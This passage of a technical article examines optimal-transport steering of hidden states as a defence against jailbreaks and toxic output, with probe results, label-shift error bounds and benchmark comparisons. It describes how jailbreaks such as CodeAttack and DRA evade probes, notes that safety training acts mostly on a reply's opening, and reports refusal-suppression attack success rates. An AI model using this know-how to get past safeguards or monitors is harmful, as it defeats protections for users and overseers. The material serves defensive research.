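A defender should compute this estimate with the plan behind the actual map. Chen and Xia use a plan based on ordinary distance, with a small extra term that favours spreading probability out. In the two-interval example, all plans have the same average distance, so the extra term determines the plan, which spreads each state over the whole destination. The estimate would then be 50%, although adding 2 gets every label wrong.

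Chen and Xia also correct the distance term, which small samples inflate in high dimensions. They split each sample in half and use the distance between the halves to remove most of this bias. In a test on 179 enzyme families, the actual errors were mostly just below Chen and Xia's bound. The test used 20 features, while a typical hidden state has about 100 times as many coordinates.

Defenders who write the prompts themselves can label them easily, because they know whether each request is harmful before wrapping it in a jailbreak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built suitable data for another purpose in *Align in Depth*. They had a model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones with similar wording, checked the results with a safety classifier, and applied the same jailbreaks to both versions.

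A test needs the wrapped harmless prompts to distinguish a method that recognises harm from one that only recognises the template. Doda, for example, built a second detector that follows the hidden states through the user's text instead of reading only the last token. It caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the probes had missed and raised fewer false alarms. But all the harmless test prompts were unwrapped, so some of this success may come from recognising the templates.

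With such data, the defender can also run the defended model and count the wrong refusals and wrong answers. An error rate measured on 400 independent prompts has a 95% margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points, whatever the dimension of the hidden states. The result applies only to the kinds of jailbreak in the sample.

### Harm becomes harder to detect during the reply

Zhang and colleagues measured how well linear probes tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3-8B. The probes were almost perfect on undisguised requests but only about 80% accurate on requests disguised by either of two jailbreaks. They fitted the probes on a tenth of the examples, so more data might narrow the gap. If the gap is real, no affine map can close it for a linear classifier, because the two combined are still a linear classifier on the original states. The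 model's later layers aren't linear, so they may separate the requests better.

Zhang and colleagues then followed the states through the reply, with a separate probe for each token position and layer. They compared harmful and harmless replies to prompts disguised by the same jailbreak. One might expect harm to become easier to detect as the harmful text appears. In the undefended model, the probes became less accurate once the reply moved past its introduction and reached the harmful details:

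| Jailbreak | How it works | Separation falls after reply token |
|---|---|---|
| FLRT | Optimises the wording of a fluent prompt | 16 |
| DRA | Disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it | 44 |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in a code-completion task | 187 |

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that reason in hidden states instead of words. The accuracy of probes for misaligned reasoning fell from 89.7% at the first of six reasoning positions to 74.0% at the last.

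Safety training also seems to act mainly on the start of a reply. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of each token in a harmful reply, given the tokens before it, and found that the first token was by far the least likely. For the second through eighth tokens, the safety-trained Llama-3-8B gave the harmful text about the same probability as the version without safety training, and sometimes a higher one.

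These results suggest two problems for a map fitted only on prompts. First, states in the reply follow a different distribution, so a good match on prompts doesn't guarantee a good match on the reply. Second, the two classes overlap more as the reply goes on, so even a map refitted to those states would have a smaller difference to act on. The map is therefore most likely to work at the end of the prompt and in the first few tokens of the reply. If a harmful reply continues beyond those tokens, applying the same map to every later token may not stop it.

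Zhang and colleagues' defence, DeepAlign, retrains the model to correct its states even after a harmful opening, both at the last tokens of that opening and in the safe text that follows. CodeAttack succeeded 90% of the time against the original model and never against the retrained one. It succeeded 86% of the time when the retraining left out the opening, and 30% when it left out the text that follows. A map might also need to be fitted on states from both parts, though this evidence comes from changing the model's weights, not from fitting a map.

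The information about harm may still be available at other positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and reads the hidden states there. Linear probes on those states were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, while the states of the last generated tokens were hard to separate. A defence could apply its map, or the test that decides whether to use the map, at these inserted tokens.

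Doda found something similar within prompts. Doda could locate the original harmful request inside the template in 279 jailbreaks that the probes had missed, and the probes detected all 279 when applied to the request's own tokens. But a rule that flags a prompt if any token scores highly also flagged every harmless test prompt, so a defender would need to know which tokens to read.

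## What happens when the share of harmful inputs changes?

Defenders often fit a map on similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but in use perhaps only one request in a hundred is harmful. This label shift matters because a map that matches two distributions exactly must give every region the same probability as the target distribution does, including the region where the model refuses.

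### Why some states must cross

As before, the map moves deployment states onto the training domain. Let $p$ be the share of deployment states that call for refusal and $q$ the share of training states that do. Suppose the later layers make no mistakes on the training domain, so they refuse exactly a share $q$ of the training states. If the map matches the two distributions exactly, the later layers also refuse a share $q$ of the deployment states, whatever $p$ is.

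If $p < q$, harmful requests can account for at most $p$ of the region's probability $q$, so harmless ones must make up the remaining $q-p$. If $p > q$, the region is too small to hold all the harmful requests, so at least $p-q$ of all states are harmful requests that land outside it and get an answer. In both cases, at least $|p-q|$ of the probability ends up on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes.

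If 50% of prompts are harmful in the training domain but only 1% are in deployment, the model wrongly refuses at least 49% of all requests. If the shares are reversed, at least 49% of all requests are harmful ones that the model answers.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves this result and illustrates it with pictures of cats and dogs. If dogs appear in half the training pictures but only a quarter of the deployment pictures, a classifier that is perfect in training can be at most 75% accurate in deployment after the two distributions are matched exactly. *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2021) shows that this limit applies to every map between the two distributions, so using a map that isn't optimal doesn't help.

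The danger arises when a defender fits the map on a sample of real traffic, or refits it as traffic changes. If the defender instead fits it with equal shares of harmful inputs on both sides, nothing forces states to cross, and the fixed map then treats a given request the same way whatever else users send.

The share of each type of request within the harmful class also matters. In clustered transport, as Makarov describes it, each starting cluster moves to the weighted average of the destination centres that receive its probability. In the earlier example, malware requests at (0, 0) should move to (0, 6) and self-harm requests at (10, 0) should move to (16, 0). Suppose the starting clusters are equal in size, but only 20% of the destination data are malware refusals. The plan must then send three fifths of the malware cluster to the self-harm replies, so the whole cluster moves to (9.6,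 2.4) instead of (0, 6).

*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, 2026) measured where displaced probability goes when transport plans carry labels from one dataset to another, for instance between two ways of measuring gene activity in cells. When a class had too few labelled examples for its share of the new data, its points went to the largest class in 30 of 33 cases and never to the nearest class. Three implementations of transport found at most 2% of one such class, whereas a vote among nearest neighbours found about 30%. The wrong labels also kept 85% of the usual confidence, so the plan's confidence did little to reveal the errors.

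### Two lower bounds

Real models make mistakes on the training domain too. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a version of the argument that allows for these mistakes. The paper is about fairness, so its two domains are groups of people.

After an exact match, the model refuses the same share $r$ of inputs in both domains. A model that refuses a share $r$ when it should refuse $p$ must be wrong on at least $|r-p|$ of inputs, and likewise for $q$. Adding the two gives

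$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + \varepsilon_{\text{dep}} \;\ge\; |r-q| + |r-p| \;\ge\; |p-q|.$$

For shares of 50% and 1%, the joint error is at least 0.49. If the match is only approximate, the bound falls by the total variation distance, so a worse match can allow a better classifier. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any region.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census data in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained a network to predict income while hiding sex from its features. At the strongest setting, the gap between the predicted rates of high income for men and women fell from 0.189 to 0.028, but the joint error rose from 0.275 to 0.360.

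Han Zhao and colleagues had derived a different lower bound for domain adaptation (their Theorem 4.3):

$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + \varepsilon_{\text{dep}} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{\text{JS}}(\text{labels}) - d_{\text{JS}}(\text{states})\big)^2.$$

It holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. If $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no label in bits, the divergence between shares of 50% and 1% is

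$$H(0.255) - \tfrac12\big(H(0.5)+H(0.01)\big) \approx 0.819 - 0.540 = 0.279.$$

When the states match perfectly, their distance is zero, so the joint error is at least $0.279/2$, or about 0.14.

This bound is much weaker than 0.49 because the proof loses tightness in two steps. It first replaces the difference between the true and predicted shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is never larger and usually smaller. For shares of 50% and 1%, the difference is 0.49 but the divergence is 0.279. The proof then uses $\sqrt a + \sqrt b \le \sqrt{2(a+b)}$, which loses a factor of two when one of the errors is zero. The direct argument uses the shares themselves, and a model can meet the resulting bound exactly. For example, a model that makes no errors on the training domain, refuses every harmful deployment request and wrongly refuses 49% of all deployment requests has a joint error of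 0.49.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest, but they show that it still holds when each domain has its own transformation. This includes a defence that moves deployment states but not training states. Both bounds are zero when the shares are equal, so neither can be used to detect a conditional mismatch.

### Label shift in the upper bound

An upper bound by Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (their Theorem 1) separates the sources of error:

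$$\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + 2K\,W_1 + \Big[1+\sup_{k,z} w_k S_k(z)\Big]\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h^*) + \mathbb E_{\text{dep}}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{dep}}|.$$

The Wasserstein distance and the label disagreement in the last term also appear in the earlier bounds. $K$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the state. The ratio $w_k$ is the share of class $k$ in deployment divided by its share in training. $S_k(z)$ is the density within class $k$ at the point $z$ in deployment divided by the same density in training, so it measures class-conditional mismatch. The classifier $h^*$ is the best available on the training domain.

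Suppose each class has the same distribution in both domains, so every $S_k(z)$ is 1, and $h^*$ has an error of 1%. If 50% of training states and 1% of deployment states are harmful, the largest $w_k$ is $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$, and the third term is about 3%. If the shares are reversed, the largest $w_k$ is 50 and the third term is 51%. The bound is therefore much larger when the training domain has too few harmful prompts than when it has too many.

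Label shift still affects this bound when the match is exact. If the training error and $W_1$ are both zero, the first three terms vanish, but the deployment error is still at least 0.49, so the last term must be too. The last term is this large because the match has turned the label shift into a conditional mismatch.

A small $W_1$ is weak evidence that a rare class has landed in the right place. If harmful requests make up 1% of traffic and all of them land 10 units from where they belong, that adds at most 0.1 to $W_1$. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound that accounts for this by dividing the $W_1$ term by the share of the rarest class. When that share is 1%, $2K\,W_1$ becomes $200K\,W_1$.

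### Separate maps and reweighting

A defender can avoid forced crossings by fitting one map to harmful states and another to harmless ones, since each map then has to match only its own class. But a classifier then has to choose the map for each request when the model runs, and its mistakes replace forced crossings as a source of error by sending requests through the wrong map.

OSTAR, the method of Kirchmeyer and colleagues, tries to match every class with a single map and no deployment labels. It moves training states onto deployment states, the opposite direction from this defence, while estimating the deployment shares. The method provably finds the right map and shares under four assumptions:

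- Each training class has its own separate region.
- The least-cost map sends each class as a whole to a single deployment class.
- Pairing each class with its true counterpart gives the smallest total $W_2$ distance.
- No deployment class has the same distribution as a mixture of the others.

A jailbreak that makes harmful requests resemble plain harmless ones can violate the third assumption, and the map may then swap the classes.

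Reweighting changes the training shares to match deployment. If harmful inputs make up 50% of training and 1% of deployment, each harmful training state gets a weight of 0.02 and each harmless one a weight of 1.98. The forced crossings disappear, but the defender has to know the deployment share. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues estimate it by dividing the deployment states into as many clusters as there are classes, then pairing clusters with training classes so that the total distance is smallest. This again assumes that the correct pairing has the smallest total distance, which they cannot check without deployment labels. They also expect the version that fits Gaussians to break down in high dimensions. With 1% harmful traffic, two clusters of hidden states might well separate code from prose instead of harmful from harmless.

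The MARS method had the best average rank in the image tests, but it could also lower accuracy. In one setting of VisDA, a benchmark for adapting from synthetic to real images, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 78.4% with no adaptation, 73.9% with the clustering version of MARS, and 64.1% when the overall distributions were matched.

### Estimating the share from a classifier's output

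Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, estimate the shares from a classifier's predictions. They assume generalized label shift, which means that each class has the same distribution of features in both domains:

$$P_{\text{train}}(z\mid y) = P_{\text{dep}}(z\mid y).$$

If the two domains differ only in their shares of harmful and harmless inputs, a classifier has the same error rate within each class in both domains. If it is wrong on at most 3% of each class in training, its overall error is at most 3% in each domain, so the two errors add up to at most 6%, whatever the shares.

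The assumption also makes the deployment share easy to calculate. Suppose a detector flags 95% of harmful training prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and it flags 5.9% of deployment traffic. Then

$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.059,$$

so $p = 1\%$. With more classes, the same calculation inverts the table of the classifier's right and wrong predictions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead solve a least-squares problem that rules out negative shares.

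This estimate is unreliable for rare classes. If the false-alarm rate in deployment is really 6%, the detector flags 6.89% of traffic and the estimate doubles to 2.1%. If it is 4%, the equation gives a negative share, which the least-squares version would turn into zero. New jailbreaks can also lower the detection rate, which violates the assumption and makes the estimate too low.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested their weights on digit recognition. The weights raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when the shares had been deliberately made unequal, compared with 1.75 points on the original data. The estimated weights did not fully converge to the true ones, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. The researchers also trained the features to bring the assumption closer to true. A defence that keeps the model frozen can't retrain the features, so it has to rely on the map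 to do this.

Le and colleagues define label shift more broadly, as the smallest label disagreement that any exact map between the domains can achieve. This includes both changes in the shares and some conditional mismatch. Their method, LDROT, trains a feature extractor and two classifiers with a transport cost that combines the distance between features with the difference between predictions. The feature distance gets more weight when two examples are similar according to a pretrained network, with similarity used as a proxy for sharing a label. Another term encourages the same prediction throughout a cluster.

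LDROT averaged 93.7% on Office-31, a set of office-object images, against 90.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The classes in that set are fairly balanced, so the result is little evidence of how LDROT would handle a fall in the share of harmful inputs from 50% to 1%. The similarity score is the weak point for a defence, because if the pretrained network rates a jailbreak as similar to harmless prompts, LDROT will tend to pull the jailbreak's features towards those of the harmless prompts.

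### Moving only part of the probability

Unbalanced transport drops the requirement to match exactly. It looks for a table $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}c_{ij} + \tau\big[\operatorname{KL}(\text{row totals}\,\|\,\mu)+\operatorname{KL}(\text{column totals}\,\|\,\nu)\big],$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of a move and $\tau$ sets the penalty for missing the required totals. *Optimal transport meets noisy label robust loss and MixUp regularization* (2022) explains that this leaves probability in place when it is costly to move, which reduces wrong links due to label shift, but adds a parameter that someone has to choose well. A very large $\tau$ brings the forced crossings back. A very small one leaves the most distant states where they are, and in a defence these may include the jailbreaks that most need moving.

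Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues found that relaxing the totals recovered only part of the loss. On images of household objects, the strongest relaxation raised average recall for under-supplied classes by 0.208, while using the true shares raised it by 0.366. Relaxation lets the plan depart from the wrong totals but doesn't determine where the released probability should go. Using the true shares did, however, lower recall for some classes that already had plenty of examples.

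*Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) compares relaxing the overall totals with relaxing them separately for each class. When only the class shares differed, relaxing the totals per class removed all links between different labels, while relaxing the overall totals left some. This advantage was less consistent when the class distributions also changed.

Wu and colleagues require only that the deployment density be at most $1+\beta$ times the training density at every point. If 50% of training states and 1% of deployment states are harmful, $\beta = 0.98$ is enough to allow a perfect classifier. This value lets 99% of the traffic land in the harmless half, but it doesn't determine which 1% goes to the harmful half. Choosing $\beta$ is also difficult. In the VisDA setting where MARS did badly, a relaxed match with $\beta = 4$ reached 94.4%, but in another VisDA setting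 the same value gave 58.6%, compared with 79.3% without adaptation.

Partial transport moves a fixed amount of the data, chosen in advance. *Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) applies it to a set of known positive examples and a mixed, unlabelled set. The plan moves only a fraction of the unlabelled set, equal to its share of positives. If the positives are known harmful prompts and 1% of the unlabelled traffic is harmful, the plan selects the 1% that matches them most closely overall.

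The defender needs to know what share of inputs is harmful. If 1% are harmful and the plan moves 2%, at least half of the inputs it moves are harmless. If it moves only 0.5%, at least half of the harmful inputs stay where they are. Even with the right share, the plan can move a harmless prompt instead of an unfamiliar jailbreak if the harmless prompt looks more like the known examples.

### When a detector chooses what to move

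A simpler defence fits the map on labelled harmful prompts and applies it only to inputs that a detector flags. Label shift then changes who gets moved. Suppose the detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

| Harmful share | Harmful requests moved | Benign requests moved | Benign share of those moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 5% |
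| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 32% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row, but the share of moved inputs that are benign rises from 5% on a balanced test set to 84% when 1% of inputs are harmful.

The effect on the 4,950 benign requests in that row depends on where the map sends them. They should be affected least if it sends them to the states of harmless prompts. In the earlier example, where the model refused above a score of 5 and the map lowered scores by 6, a benign request with a score of 6 would move to 0, so the model would answer it instead of refusing. But the map would remove the refusal signal from the 950 harmful requests in the same way.

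If the destination is non-toxic text, the model should still answer but might avoid language the task requires. For example, a moderator who asks what a slur in a reported message means could get an evasive reply.

If the destination is **refused harmful prompts**, a map that works as intended makes the model refuse all 4,950 flagged benign requests, about five for every harmful one it stops. The mass-crossing argument gives the same 84%, because only 16% of the flagged inputs are harmful, while every state at the destination comes from a refused harmful prompt.

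The safeguards that Dalili and colleagues built into COBRAS would probably do little for these benign requests. COBRAS pushes a state less if it already points towards the desired side. This protects benign states when the desired side is harmless, but when it is refusal, benign states usually point away from it and get a strong push. The support gate may not help either, since many false alarms probably trigger the detector because they resemble the harmful examples.

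If the conditional shift tested by Aziz and colleagues changed refusal rates as much as it did in their low-resource language tests, then on 100,000 requests with 1% harmful, the model would refuse about 230 more harmful requests and 2,900 more harmless ones.

When 1% of requests are harmful, a detector that catches 95% of them needs a false-alarm rate below 0.96% to keep benign requests under half of those moved. One way to reach that rate is to move a request only when two detectors both flag it. If each had the original error rates and their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 90% of harmful requests and flag 0.25% of benign ones, and about 22% of the moved requests would be benign. Two detectors that read the same hidden states are likely to share many of their mistakes, so the benign share would probably be higher.

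## How well do transport maps reduce harmful output in tests?

Most safety tests of transport maps measure toxic language. Researchers give a model the opening of a text, let it write a continuation, and use a classifier to detect toxicity. In most of these tests, maps cut toxic continuations by about half or more, usually with a small loss in general ability. However, the tests use base models, which have not been trained to refuse requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

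### The 2024 test of Activation Transport

Rodríguez and colleagues tested Activation Transport, which applies a separate linear map to each coordinate of the hidden state. They used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings from the web, many of which lead models to produce toxic language. A small language model trained to recognise toxicity classified the continuations. Averaged over five runs, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% in Llama-3-8B.

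Accuracy on MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions used to check general ability, fell by 1.8 percentage points in Gemma, to 51.3%, and by 0.8 points in Llama, to 64.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so Gemma lost about 6% of its margin over guessing and Llama about 2%.

A plain mean shift did about as well as Activation Transport. It lowered toxicity to 0.54% in Gemma and 1.38% in Llama, with slightly smaller losses in MMLU accuracy (1.5 and 0.7 points). In Gemma, the two methods differ by two toxic continuations in 10,000, far less than the variation between runs. Activation Transport adjusts the spread of each coordinate as well as its average, but this had no measurable benefit here.

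The measured reduction depends on which model judges toxicity. Rodríguez and colleagues also asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, whether each continuation was toxic. It flagged 13.4% of Gemma's continuations without the map and 4.1% with it, a 3.2-fold reduction, whereas the classifier's scores showed a 7.5-fold reduction. For Llama-3-8B, the reduction was 2.2-fold by the chat model's ratings and 4.3-fold by the classifier's. One possible reason is that the map removes crude words more reliably than it removes hostility in politer language, but the experiment can't confirm this.

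A model can also avoid toxic language by repeating itself or writing nonsense. Rodríguez and colleagues checked for repetition with a score that equals 1 when all the continuations are identical. The score barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.134. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text, and ruled out any setting that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by 1 or more. Gemma's perplexity rose from 14.0 to 14.8.

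### Where to apply the map

Each layer of these models has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part then processes each token separately. Gemma also has a normalisation step after each part, which rescales its output. Rodríguez and colleagues steered one kind of output at a time, throughout the model:

| Model | Output steered | Toxic continuations | Change in MMLU accuracy |
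|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Attention | 0.90% | −0.9 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | Normalisation | 0.56% | −1.8 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP | 1.30% | −1.2 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Attention | 1.35% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-3-8B | MLP | 2.23% | −3.4 points |

In Llama, steering the MLP outputs instead of the attention outputs left more toxic text and reduced accuracy about four times as much. The headline results use the best setting for each model, which Rodríguez and colleagues chose using the same toxicity scores they report. They chose settings for the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a developer who must choose the layers in advance might get a worse result.

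Activation Transport was still much less sensitive to the choice of layer outputs than its closest competitor, which shifts states along a direction found by a linear classifier. In Gemma's attention outputs, the competitor was slightly better than Activation Transport, with 0.74% toxic continuations and a loss of only 0.5 points on MMLU. But in the MLP outputs, 4.50% of its continuations were toxic, slightly more than with no steering.

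The choice of tokens used to fit the maps also affects both toxicity and accuracy. In one experiment on Gemma, maps fitted on the last token of each sentence reduced toxicity to 0.47%, compared with 0.70% for maps fitted on the average over all tokens. But the last-token maps lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points, while the maps fitted on averages lowered it by 1.2.

### Repeat tests by other groups

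Abdullaev et al. and Dixon et al. both reran Activation Transport in 2026 to compare it with their own methods. The table gives the share of continuations of RealToxicityPrompts that a classifier judged toxic.

| Test | Model | No steering | Activation Transport | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 0.56% | 87% |
| Original | Llama-3-8B | 5.80% | 1.35% | 77% |
| CHaRS comparison | Gemma-2-2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 77% |
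| CHaRS comparison | Llama-3-8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 60% |
| CHaRS comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 48% |
| Data-weighting comparison | Gemma-2-2B | 3.3% | 0.5% | 85% |
| Data-weighting comparison | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6% | 1.9% | 47% |

The effect is therefore real, though it was smaller in the repeat tests and varied between models. The weak result for Llama-3.2-3B may come from the choice of layers. Dixon and colleagues steered that model's MLP outputs, which had also given the least benefit for Llama in the original test. The drop in MMLU score was also large, at 4.5 points.

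CHaRS, which blends translations between clusters of hidden states, reduced toxicity further. For this test, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted it one layer at a time, as in Activation Transport.

| Model | Toxic continuations with Activation Transport | Toxic continuations with CHaRS | MMLU with no steering | MMLU with Activation Transport | MMLU with CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.67% | 0.53% | 53.0% | 51.8% | 50.7% |
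| Llama-3-8B | 1.93% | 1.23% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.80% | 1.03% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

In Llama and Qwen, CHaRS produced over a third fewer toxic continuations than Activation Transport, with almost no further drop in MMLU score. Toxicity scores from the chat model used as a judge were also lower with CHaRS in all three models. In Gemma, however, the MMLU score fell by 2.3 points with CHaRS, compared with 1.3 with Activation Transport, and perplexity was also higher. Abdullaev and colleagues' conclusion that CHaRS doesn't reduce general ability relative to Activation Transport is therefore doubtful for Gemma.

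### Joint fitting and weighted data

Dixon and colleagues used three sets of test prompts. Besides RealToxicityPrompts, they used TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity), a set of prompts meant to get past the safeguards of chat models, and a third set that appears to consist of comments from Jigsaw, the dataset they used to fit the maps. The table shows the share of continuations from Llama-3.2-3B that a chat model judged toxic:

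| Method | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts | TET | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.8% | 12.3% | 22.4% | 56.2% |
| Activation Transport | 25.7% | 7.1% | 19.3% | 51.7% |
| Activation Transport, weighted data | 17.7% | 6.4% | 19.5% | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 10.1% | 4.7% | 11.5% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted data | 5.2% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 55.4% |

LinEAS, which fits the maps of all layers jointly, did much better than Activation Transport on every measure. Giving more weight to the clearest examples of toxicity halved the remaining toxicity on the Jigsaw prompts without lowering the MMLU score. The gains on the other two sets were smaller. Dixon and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this test, so some of these smaller gains may be due to chance.

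With Activation Transport, weighting the data lowered MMLU accuracy to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model this impaired may write less toxic text partly because it can no longer write sensible text of any kind, so its toxicity score is weak evidence of safety.

The two judges also give different results for Activation Transport in this model. On the Jigsaw prompts, toxicity fell from 21.9% to 10.0% according to the classifier but barely changed according to the chat model. In Gemma, both judges measured large reductions. Evaluating a map with only one of these judges could therefore be misleading.

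### Why did Activation Transport do so poorly in the COBRAS comparison?

In July 2026, Dalili and colleagues reported much weaker results for Activation Transport. They compared it with their own method, COBRAS, which moves hidden states in several small steps towards desired samples and away from undesired ones. The scores below are average toxicity ratings, from 0 to 1, given by Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic.

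| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.255 | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.194 |
| Activation Transport | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.199 | 0.181 |
| Gaussian map | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.176 |
| Mean shift | 0.076 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.119 |
| COBRAS | 0.138 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.114 |

Activation Transport lowered the average by only 6% to 9%, while COBRAS lowered it by 41% to 54%. The mean shift also did better than Activation Transport on all four models, although the two had been about equal in the original test.

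Part of the gap comes from the measure, because an average score can fall much less than the share of toxic continuations. Suppose 94 of 100 continuations score 0.15 and the other six score 0.9, for an average of 0.195. If a map lowers five of the six to 0.15, the share of toxic continuations falls from 6% to 1%, a reduction of 83%, but the average falls only to 0.158, a reduction of 19%. The measure can't explain the whole gap, though, because COBRAS halved the same average in Llama.

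Dalili and colleagues also used 500 toxic prompts, which probably make toxic continuations harder to prevent. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the full RealToxicityPrompts collection are toxic.

The number of layers may matter more. Rodríguez and colleagues steered every output of a given kind, which in Gemma meant 52 normalisation steps. Dalili and colleagues describe steering at a single layer, and they reimplemented the competing methods in a shared codebase. If they applied Activation Transport at one layer too, they tested a much weaker version of it. That would also fit the stronger results of Dixon and colleagues, who steered all layers.

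Dalili and colleagues use the hidden state of the last token instead of an average over tokens. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap, since in the original experiments maps fitted on last tokens reduced toxicity slightly more than maps fitted on averages.

The mean shift may have done well because it was applied at high strength. For methods with an adjustable strength, Dalili and colleagues tried several values and reported the best. The values they tried in Llama were 1 and a range from 4 to 6. By their formula, a strength of 4 moves each state by four times the difference between the two averages. Activation Transport stops at full transport, so it can't push states past the destination.

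In Falcon, the mean shift brought toxicity down to 0.076, but it also raised the perplexity of the model's text, as measured by another language model, from 15 to 76. COBRAS kept perplexity at 15 in Falcon and raised it by 7% to 11% in the other three models.

The COBRAS scores come from a version without the support gate, the component that weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts. The gate could make COBRAS less effective on toxic prompts that differ from the fitting data, but Dalili and colleagues did not measure this. They tested general ability only with maps fitted for truthfulness, so the effect of their toxicity maps on MMLU scores is unknown.

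### How much of the benefit comes from transport?

Activation Transport tied with the mean shift in the original test. This suggests that, at least in those two models, transport maps reduce toxicity mostly by pushing states in roughly the right direction rather than by matching the destination distribution.

The Gaussian map, which also matches the correlations between coordinates, scored almost the same as Activation Transport. This is weak evidence that matching correlations doesn't help, because Dalili and colleagues had only 5,000 toxic and 5,000 benign sentences for fitting, too few to estimate covariances well in 4,096 dimensions.

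COBRAS had the lowest toxicity in three of the four models, but in Mistral its lead over the next best method, SphericalSteer, was only 0.003, less than the variation between runs. In Llama the lead was larger, with toxicity of 0.107 against 0.123. SphericalSteer rotates hidden states towards one fixed direction and uses no transport plan. COBRAS also differs from it in taking several steps and in steering away from undesired samples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the transport plan contributed.

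Abdullaev and colleagues isolated the effect of the transport plan in CHaRS, but they tested it as an attack that suppresses refusal, not as a defence. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they kept the clusters and changed only the rule for pairing them. With five clusters, the attack succeeded on 95% of the test prompts using the transport plan, 77% when each cluster was paired with its nearest neighbour, and 42% when each cluster was spread evenly over all destinations. Five was the best number of clusters for the transport plan, but not for the other two rules. At their own best numbers, nearest-neighbour pairing reached 94%, one prompt fewer out of 104 than the transport plan, and even spreading reached 88%. The transport plan was therefore better than even spreading, but had no clear advantage over a well-tuned nearest-neighbour rule.

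The better results for CHaRS and LinEAS on toxicity suggest that a more flexible map or a better fitting procedure can help. But neither comparison included a mean shift tested on the same prompts, with the same freedom to adjust its strength. That test would show whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

### Toxic continuations are not jailbreaks

A toxicity test measures whether a base model continues a text without offensive language, while a jailbreak test measures whether a chat model gives harmful help when an attacker chooses the prompt. Base models have little or no refusal behaviour, so a toxicity test can't measure whether a map restores refusals that a jailbreak has suppressed.

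Dixon and colleagues also limited the model's output to 32 tokens, but detailed harmful instructions are much longer. A map that works for 32 tokens may fail later in the reply, where Zhang and colleagues found harm harder to detect.

Of these experiments, the one using TET prompts comes closest to a jailbreak test. Activation Transport was less effective on TET than on RealToxicityPrompts. Based on the classifier's scores, it removed 64% of toxic continuations on TET in Gemma, compared with 85% on RealToxicityPrompts, and 28% compared with 47% in Llama-3.2-3B. The pattern was the same in both models when a chat model was the judge. This suggests that a map is less effective on prompts designed to elicit toxic output. But the judges scored only toxicity, and neither model had safeguards to bypass.

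Of these four papers, only the one by Abdullaev and colleagues includes jailbreaking experiments, and these are attacks meant to remove refusal. They used plainly worded harmful requests, whereas a defence has to work on disguised ones.

The toxicity tests used models with up to 8 billion parameters. Abdullaev and colleagues steered models with up to 32 billion, but only to suppress refusal, so it isn't clear whether the toxicity results would hold in larger models.

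### Other safety uses of optimal transport

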